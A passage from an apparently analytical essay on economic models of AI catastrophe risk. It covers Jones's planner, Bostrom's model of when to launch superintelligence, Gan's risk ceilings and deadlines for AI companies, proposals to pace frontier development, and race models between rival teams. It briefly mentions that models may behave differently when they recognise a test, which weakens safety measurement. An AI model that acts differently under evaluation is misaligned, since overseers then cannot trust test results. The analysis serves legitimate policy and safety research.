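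Jones's formula shows why people might disagree about how much risk to accept. At a curvature of 2 and a hazard of 1 percent, a person with average consumption would run the AI for 4.5 years. Someone with half the average would run it for 11 years, and someone with twice the average would never start. A model with a single planner leaves out this conflict. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose public conduct suggests that they are unusually willing to take risks. Jones's formula would instead predict that people so rich are unusually cautious.

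Another objection is that the planner undercounts future people. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that the two differ for a society that counts its descendants, because births can offset individual deaths but not extinction. The paradox in the title is that a higher chance of extinction also makes people discount the future more, which weakens their reason to prevent it.

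Giving future people more weight can make Jones's planner either more or less careful, depending on whether AI lowers mortality. In one test, he lowered the discount rate until the distant future counted almost as much as the present. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stayed the same, but rose from 30 to 91 percent if AI halved mortality. The rise is partly because he held the birth rate constant, so lower mortality made the population grow faster forever. When he instead fixed the number of births each year and doubled the length of life, the acceptable risk was 50 percent. Both results require the planner to value a larger population for its own sake. Someone who cares about average wellbeing would not accept them, nor would someone who counts only the people alive today, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in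 his model of when to launch superintelligence.

The case for spending on safety depends less on future people. Jones's central answer is 15.8 percent of GDP with no weight on future people, and counting one future generation the size of the present one raises it to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, defend leaving future people out. They argue that giving full weight to the long-term future would require extreme sacrifices from people today, which no democratic government could demand, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do now.

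## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Jones found that a planner would accept far more risk from AI if AI also made people live longer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a model on that effect, counting only the interests of people alive today. He argues that for them, launching superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

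The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

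(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly hazard of death before the launch, and m₁ is the yearly hazard after a successful launch. Quality of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after a successful one. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

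The 40 years come from population statistics, while the 1,400 years are an assumption about what medicine will achieve and who will receive it. In reply to a reader, Bostrom said he meant only to show that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

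In the next version, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Houlden had already added pauses for safety work to Jones's planner. The original code sometimes failed to find the best policy, and an August 2025 correction to Houlden's analysis showed that pausing was optimal in some cases.

A simplified form of Bostrom's rule ignores the value of life before the launch and looks only at the chance of benefiting from it. Suppose that the yearly hazard of death is m, the initial risk of catastrophe is p₀ and the risk falls at a continuous rate s. The chance that someone alive today lives until a launch at time t and survives it is

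e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))

If the current risk is p, waiting slightly longer reduces this chance at the rate m, because people die, and increases it at the rate s × p/(1 − p), because the launch becomes safer. The two rates are equal when

p = m/(m + s)

Anyone following the rule waits until the risk has fallen to this level and then launches. The initial risk affects how long that takes, but not the level itself. With m at 0.025, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and an initial risk of 50 percent, the rule gives:

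| Rate of safety progress, s | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% (already met) | None |
| 0.05 | 33% | 8.1 years |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.7 years |

Bostrom's own rule has m₀ − m₁ in the numerator instead of m, which makes little difference because m₁ is so small. He also states progress as the percentage by which the risk falls each year. A 10 percent yearly reduction is an s of 0.105, and a 50 percent one is an s of 0.69. At these rates the simplified rule gives waits of 9.1 and 3.8 years, close to the 9.4 and 3.9 years in his table. Both versions recommend launching at once when the reduction is 1 percent a year.

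One entry in Bostrom's table is wrong. For an initial risk of 95 percent and 1 percent yearly progress, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4. A reader found the error by reprogramming the model.

### Why faster progress can lengthen the wait

As s rises, the wait goes from nothing to about nine years and then shrinks again. When safety research achieves little, waiting barely lowers the risk, and people die in the meantime. Somewhat faster progress makes waiting worthwhile, so the rule sets a lower target for the risk, which takes years to reach. With very fast progress the target is lower still, but the risk falls to it quickly.

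At an initial risk of 50 percent, the wait is zero until s reaches 0.025. It then rises to a peak of 9.3 years when s is about 0.083, and falls after that. News that safety research is going better than expected could therefore be a reason to launch later or sooner, depending on the earlier estimate of s. A tornado chart with 0.05 and about 0.165 as its low and high values of s would show no effect, because the wait is 8.1 years at both.

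Faster progress always lowers the risk that the rule accepts at launch, but it can move the launch date in either direction.

Launching a few years before or after the optimal date makes little difference to life expectancy. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching at once gives an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting the optimal 9.4 years gives about 910. Waiting 5 or 15 years gives about 875.

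### Discounting and the quality of later life

The very high acceptable risks in the model depend on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the largest risk worth taking from 97 percent to 44 percent.

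The table gives Bostrom's optimal waits for an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Discount rate | Quality of life after launch | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as now | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5% | Same as now | 3 years | 10.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% | Same as now | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 5% | Same as now | 56 years | 12.5 years | 4.0 years |
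| 3% | Twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 3% | Ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |

The discount rate hardly matters, over the range considered, if safety research halves the risk every year. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice varies from launching at once to waiting 56 years, depending on the discount rate. How much the discount rate, a value judgment, is worth debating therefore depends on the empirical question of how fast safety research reduces the risk.

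The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the optimal wait, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to benefit. With 10 percent yearly progress and a 3 percent discount rate, the optimal wait is 4.1 years if life becomes ten times as good and still about 3.6 years if it becomes infinitely good.

Discounting has two opposite effects. It shrinks the value of centuries of extra life, which makes a dangerous launch less attractive, but it also makes people less willing to wait for a better life. Bostrom notes that the second effect wins if the improvement in quality is large enough. His equations put the change of sign at

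q₁/q₀ = 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, discounting brings the launch forward when life after it is more than 1.23 times as good as life now. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, that threshold rises to 3.4 times. Bostrom's results for a life twice as good fit these thresholds. At an initial risk of 95 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 13.8 to 11.8 years when the risk falls by 10 percent a year, but lengthens it from 39 to 48.5 years when the risk falls by 1 percent a year.

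Bostrom also lets each extra year of life count for less than the one before, which resembles the curvature of utility in Jones's model. This lengthens the 6.7-year wait to 8.4 years.

### Why the pause comes late

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom also divides the wait into two periods: the time developers spend working towards a system they could deploy, and the time they then choose to hold it back. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the second period, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

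In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists. The last column of the table uses the simplified rule to show how high the risk must be at each stage for waiting to be worthwhile.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Waiting is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% | 2% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 8% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 33% |
| Fourth | No end | 2% | 55% |

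If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to 35 percent in the first stage and 26 percent in the second. Waiting longer would be worthwhile only if the risk were still above 33 percent, so the developers launch after 1.3 years. If the risk starts at 80 percent, it is still 42 percent after the second stage, so they also wait through the third and launch after 6.3 years. For all seven of Bostrom's starting risks in this scenario, these thresholds give the same length of pause as his full model, which also includes discounting, a better life after launch and the declining value of extra years.

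The length of the pause in Bostrom's model depends largely on how long the stages are assumed to last. Across his eight scenarios, 32 of the 44 pauses end exactly when a stage ends. The argument for pausing late therefore requires only a burst of progress once the system exists, but the recommended length of a few months or a year or so reflects a guess about how long that burst will last.

Bostrom next allows the decision-maker to speed up the first period. If the system would normally be ten years away, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year in the meantime, the best policy is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

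The slogan assumes that developers who hurried will still be able to stop. Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead of its competitors, which leaves it little room to pause on its own. If a pause turns out to be impossible, developers who hurried will have given up years of earlier safety work and gained nothing in exchange.

In a final version, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is, so they run safety tests. A system with a 20 percent risk has a 20 percent chance of failing each test. The developers launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another scenario, with faster progress in the third stage, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

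Both changes raise expected utility in the model because the developers can respond to what they learn, but the gain is at most 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes the small gain to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive, and adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### Who counts, and what they want

The model's restriction to people now alive drew the most criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", arguing that it lets Bostrom present a case for haste and then disown it as the mere result of a calculation. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance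 of immortality.

Bostrom replied to readers that he does not endorse the standpoint as a complete view. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside others, and that we should work out what each implies. He also argued that the standpoint is closer to how governments act than a view that counts all possible future people equally, since governments spend much more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

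A small departure from the standpoint can make the best wait much longer. One reader reran the model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. It rose so much because life expectancy changes very little around the best date. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 percent.

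Another objection is that the model leaves out much of what living people want. Jan Kulveit pointed out in the same discussion that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours haste, so the two roughly cancel out. That may be right about relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue, and no similar wish favours haste. Bostrom said this wish belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he has not written.

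Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the options. But humanity is many people, and his own model implies that they would disagree. With an s of 0.1 and an initial risk of 50 percent, the best choice under the simplified rule is to launch at once for someone with 10 years left, and to wait more than 12 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor would generally gain from an earlier launch, and he argues that giving priority to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

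### Progress that depends on more than time

No one has measured the rate of safety progress. In the model, the risk falls over time, whatever people do with that time. Bostrom divides the process into stages, which lets the rate change, but he still sets each stage's rate in advance. In reality the rate could depend on how much computing power safety researchers get, or on whether a pause stops the experiments they learn from.

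Bostrom lists several ways a pause could make matters worse. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress jumps when the pause ends. In each case, the risk could fall more slowly than the model assumes, or rise. He concludes that the model by itself does not support any particular policy. Some readers replied that most items on the list describe failed pauses, and that a pause that also stopped hardware and algorithm research would avoid the jump.

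The model's rule fixes a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level, so following it wouldn't mean delaying forever. One reader had worried that it would, since each year's population would again have 40 years left and again prefer to wait. Bostrom does describe a similar danger outside the model. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may find its own reasons to postpone the launch.

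### Other routes to a longer life

Bostrom's main results assume that mortality stays at its present level until the launch. Several readers thought this gave too little weight to other ways of extending life, such as medical research on ageing, or cryonics (preserving bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later). If either worked, people could wait for safer AI without losing their chance of a very long life.

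Bostrom agrees that such advances would justify a longer wait. In his basic model, without discounting, cutting mortality by 90 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 to about 32 years. The effect is smaller when he combines a fall in mortality with a 3 percent discount rate and a burst of safety progress. In the scenario described above, lowering mortality to that of healthy 20-year-olds lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it starts at 80 percent.

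Bostrom gives detailed schedules for safety research but no probability that the advances will happen. One reader objected that the main tables therefore treat the chance as close to zero. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medical research, which he counts as another reason to pause late. The objection is still valid, because even a moderate chance of a breakthrough within 20 years would make waiting less harmful for most people alive today.

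### The same rule for humanity as a whole

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that starts from the opposite moral standpoint. Its aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives, so individual deaths don't count. Waiting has a cost only because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. Binder's condition is to launch when the proportional rate at which a safe outcome becomes more likely equals the background hazard of extinction, h. If risk falls at a constant rate s, that means launching when

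p = h/(h + s)

The table uses the simplified version of Bostrom's rule but replaces the individual death rate, about 2.5 percent a year, with the background hazard of extinction, which is presumably much lower. It assumes a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and an initial AI risk of 50 percent.

| Rate of safety progress, s | Wait, people alive today | Wait, humanity's survival | Risk at launch, humanity's survival |
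|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 170 years | 9% |
| 0.05 | 8 years | 65 years | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 39 years | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 11 years | 0.2% |

The choice of moral standpoint matters most when safety research is slow. At s = 0.01, changing the standpoint can move the recommended launch from right away to 170 years from now, while at s = 0.5 the difference is about six years.

It also changes the effect of faster progress. As progress gets faster, the wait still rises and then falls, but with the lower hazard it peaks at an s of about 0.003. Across the table's range, faster progress brings the launch forward for someone concerned with humanity's survival, whereas for people alive today it first delays the launch.

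Pausing before launching a finished system makes sense from both standpoints, but a planner concerned with humanity's survival would not keep the pause short. In the scenario with four stages and an initial risk of 50 percent, Binder's condition gives a pause of about 78 years instead of 1.3. Such a planner would also not hurry towards the system, because each year of safety work before it exists reduces the risk by 5 percent, compared with 2 percent for each of the last years of the pause.

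These long waits depend on a background hazard that nobody can measure well. If that hazard were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the wait when s is 0.1 would fall from 39 years to 17.

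## Limits on risk and delay when the productivity of safety research is unknown

Bostrom's rule allows launch to be delayed until the risk is low enough. In 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies proposed "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that the signatories of a joint statement wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

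About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the government:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models and use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish.
3. Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
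4. Outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, and no company may exceed a limit such as 1 percent a month.

The group thinks the fourth option would be best if done well, though that option depends on the assessors' judgement. The group also admits that the limit is enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

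Competition with China also limits delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the United States could slow down alone for roughly that long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), similarly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time without losing America's lead.

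The delays offered so far are shorter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on AI that improves AI among five principles for legislation. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models lie ahead, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks, or 12 to 18 months if each lasted 60 to 90 days.

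Kaplan describes another approach, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on levels of capability and not pass each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This ties the pace of AI development to progress on safety, but puts no limit on the delay.

Whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger. Nobody has measured it. A few months may be enough to meet a given limit on danger if productivity is high, but meeting the same limit could take years if it is low.

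### A stock of safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan built a model around this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model follows one AI company from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's compute doubles every six months. Normally, 50 percent goes into making AI more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

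In Bostrom's model the risk falls as time passes. In Gan's it falls only as safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and speed is how fast F is rising. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of operating a model of that capability for a month. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

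Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so the total step hazard stays the same, but the company spends longer operating dangerous models. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would therefore raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because compute would keep growing during the pause and the company would later pass through the most dangerous levels faster.

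The stock of knowledge grows each month by

a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05))

where s is the share of compute spent on safety and a is productivity. Gan sets a to 1 at the value that fits his main scenario. At that value and the usual 5 percent share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all the compute into safety is a 20-fold increase, but knowledge then grows only 2.74 times as fast.

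### The least productivity that could work

Gan caps hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Gan also sets a deadline, under which AI must reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means an average wait of about 11 days for a catastrophe. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute on safety and *a* = 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

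The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it would take at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay. If research is only a times as productive as the fitted value, the learning takes 17.2/a months, which is within 30 months only if a is at least 0.57. At half the fitted productivity, it would take more than 34 months. When a is below 0.57, no rule can complete the learning in time, whatever order it puts the work in.

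Reaching 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the AI and ignores the step hazard. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work, in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed development path exactly a year late, using 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent and putting the remaining 87.5 percent into safety.

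This policy meets both limits if a is at least 0.69, 21 percent above the minimum. Most of that difference comes from the step hazard, which requires one more halving at the end.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both limits? | Loss of services to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No, under any rule | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
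| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. At full speed, the probability is 75 percent with the fitted productivity, and Gan puts it at 93.5 percent with half that productivity. Comparing 8 percent with 75 percent therefore understates the policy's benefit.

Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the services of the first two years. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because services are far more valuable after the takeoff. Gan doesn't weight services by the chance that people are still alive and in control to enjoy them. If a catastrophe would end the services, customers could expect much more from them under the policy than at full speed.

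The ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy's total risk is much lower because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

### One group's judgements

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements: a takeoff of 18 months, a 75 percent risk at full speed, 40 percent under a good system of risk limits, three leading companies and about a year before a rival catches up. The group offered these figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan chose other inputs himself, including the shares of compute and the diminishing returns to safety research, and says none of them are estimates.

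Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating the system of risk limits as a 12-month pause at the start with no growth in compute. Repeating his calculation with 60 percent instead of 40, and the same ceiling, gives a minimum learning time of 31.5 months, which is too long for any rule to meet the deadline. Changing one guess about how much risk limits would reduce risk can therefore make a feasible promise impossible to keep.

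Many people put the risk at full speed well below 75 percent. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put it at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. He finds that a lower figure leaves his productivity thresholds unchanged, but this is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, one threshold would fall from 0.57 to 0.35 and the other from 0.69 to 0.46.

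A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep, but customers lose more services. When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months and refits the model, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59. The share of five-year services lost under the policy rises from 13 to 43 percent, because customers now wait until month 48. The loss therefore depends far more on when customers get their services back than on the thresholds.

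### What widens the gap

Gan's two thresholds are close together only if research done early keeps its value. In the table, the thresholds are multiples of the fitted productivity at the start of the takeoff.

| How safety research works | No rule can succeed below | Gan's policy succeeds from |
|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, all knowledge kept | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Productivity triples as AI improves | 0.22 | 0.64 |
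| Half of early knowledge is lost as AI improves | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The lower threshold in the second row is calculated as if the company learned at the final, highest rate throughout, although it has no such AI at the start. The lower threshold in the third row leaves out the loss. In both rows, the true limit is therefore higher than the lower threshold, and could be much higher.

A looser ceiling also widens the proportional gap between the thresholds, because the extra halving for the step hazard is then a larger part of the task. At a ceiling of 1 a month, the second threshold is 72 percent above the first. Slower growth in compute also widens the gap, but by less. If all hazard came from operating models, the gap would be 3.3 percent with compute doubling every six months and 10.6 percent with doubling every two years.

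Amodei gives a reason to expect the case in the second row. He compares studying alignment using 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If stronger models keep making safety research more productive, it might be better to pause later, as Bostrom's model also suggests.

Gan tests this by moving a 12-month pause along the full-speed path and sending the freed research compute to safety. With constant productivity, pausing at the start is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Tripled productivity doesn't change the best start. If half of early knowledge is also lost, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. A late pause may also come after the company has exceeded the monthly ceiling.

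### Finding where a policy fails

Calculating the value of information requires a probability distribution for every unknown. Gan instead finds the value of an unknown at which a policy fails and asks whether the regulator can rule that value out. In the invented model at the start, someone sure that delay would remove more than about 22 percent of the risk could choose to delay without estimating how likely each higher percentage was.

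Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a broader version called robust decision making. It suits problems such as water planning under climate change, where there are many unknowns and people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test each policy against many combinations of inputs and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them. They often measure a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for each combination. In a step called scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a short description of the conditions that account for most of a policy's failures. People can then judge whether those conditions are believable, or change the policy to cope with them.

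That description is a single threshold when there is one unknown and a boundary when there are two. The next table applies Gan's formulas to different deadlines, with the ceiling unchanged.

| Delay allowed | No rule can succeed below | Gan's policy succeeds from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The policy fails when research is unproductive and the permitted delay is short, so a regulator unsure about productivity would gain a lot from allowing a longer delay. The risk ceiling matters less because it enters through a logarithm. Halving the ceiling raises the first threshold from 0.57 to 0.67, while halving the permitted delay raises it to 0.72.

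Gan also tested six rules on ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in how productive research is, whether its results last, whether it also makes AI more capable, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. The table shows how many percentage points each rule subtracts from the 75 percent risk, along with regrets calculated from his results.

| Rule | Worst result | Best result | Largest regret |
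|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15.3 | 70.9 | 5.5 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 20.8 | 67.8 | 9.9 |
| More safety research, at customers' expense | 7.4 | 43.7 | 31.4 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 6.4 | 16.7 | 57.1 |
| AI research with older models only | −12.1 | 36.0 | 51.8 |
| Ceiling on hazard | −24.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 |

The ceiling on monthly hazard has both the best single result and the worst. It caps the hazard but lets the delay vary with the productivity of safety research, whereas rules that fix how a company uses its compute also fix the dates and let the risk vary. If research is weak, the company can spend so long at the ceiling that the total risk rises. The simulated ceiling is also crude, because the company slows down only when it reaches the limit. Gan's policy of learning first can meet the same kind of ceiling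 at much lower risk.

These results overstate how well every rule that needs careful setting would work. Gan adjusts the rules separately for each version so that all of them except the third use exactly a year of delay, which a regulator who didn't know which version was true could not do.

A simpler approach is to choose measures that would do little harm if pacing proved to be a mistake. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes this approach because its writers are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. One of its tests is whether a measure affects only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

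### Which worst cases to admit

A worst-case rule doesn't require probabilities, but the resulting choice depends on which cases the analyst includes. Someone applying it to the whole table would choose the pause with safety research, whose worst result is 20.8 points. If the analyst leaves out the two versions in which safety research is half or a quarter as productive, the minimum shares have the best worst result, at 47.2 points against 41.9. Someone minimising regret would choose the minimum shares with or without those versions.

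Gan's own result has the same weakness. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, no regulator could guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. The guarantee depends on ruling out the lowest values, which nobody can do with certainty. In practice, ruling out a value means treating it as unlikely enough to ignore, so the guarantee still relies on an unstated judgment about probability.

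Estimating the probability of meeting both limits can be more useful. Suppose a regulator thinks productivity is as likely to be above the fitted value as below it, and is 95 percent confident that it lies within a factor of four of that value (a lognormal distribution). There is then about a 70 percent chance that Gan's policy meets both limits, and about a 20 percent chance that no rule could. Under a strict worst-case rule, the regulator would learn only that it can't guarantee both. However, these percentages depend on an invented distribution, and the argument for the threshold method is that nobody can justify a particular distribution.

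### Evidence on safety productivity

The measurements that companies have begun to publish don't show how much hazard their safety research removes. Anthropic, for example, reports figures on automation and compute, and how well it oversees its AI agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, is about the pace of research as a whole. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* concludes that even the size of the acceleration, and the risks it might bring, are poorly understood.

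Measuring the productivity of safety research requires measuring the hazard before and after a piece of research, which is hard because the catastrophe has never happened. Researchers could count how often models misbehave in tests, but halving that rate might not halve the chance that people lose control, especially if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk report on the leading companies gives no numerical estimates of risk. Assessors would have to produce such estimates to enforce a ceiling on risk, and a regulator could use the same estimates to judge whether the ceiling could be kept.

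Partial evidence would still be valuable. If a study ruled out productivities between 0.69 and 1, the regulator could switch to the policy with the lowest loss of services in Gan's analysis. The regulator would then learn for 7.5 months instead of 12, and the loss of five-year services would fall from 13 to 4.1 percent. Part of that reduction comes from accepting more danger, since at the fitted productivity this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent under the more cautious one.

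## Races and agreements between rivals

A government can slow down the companies it regulates, but not its rivals abroad. Several models therefore treat the risk from AI as the outcome of a race in which each side decides how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest. Its level of danger depends on the number of teams, how much they mind losing, how much skill matters relative to risk-taking, and what the teams know about one another.

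### Trading safety for speed

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after any disaster, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care whose AI works, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

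The upper limit on capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. A team gains only one point by giving up all safety, so if capabilities range from 0 to 10, skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

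s = µ/(e × n)

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Adding teams lowers the safety level each team chooses, because a team's own risk-taking hurts it only if it wins.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and would get about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The leader therefore can't set its safety above Δ/e, or the second team would gain by overtaking. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

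In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the biggest risks. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for all three cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
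| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
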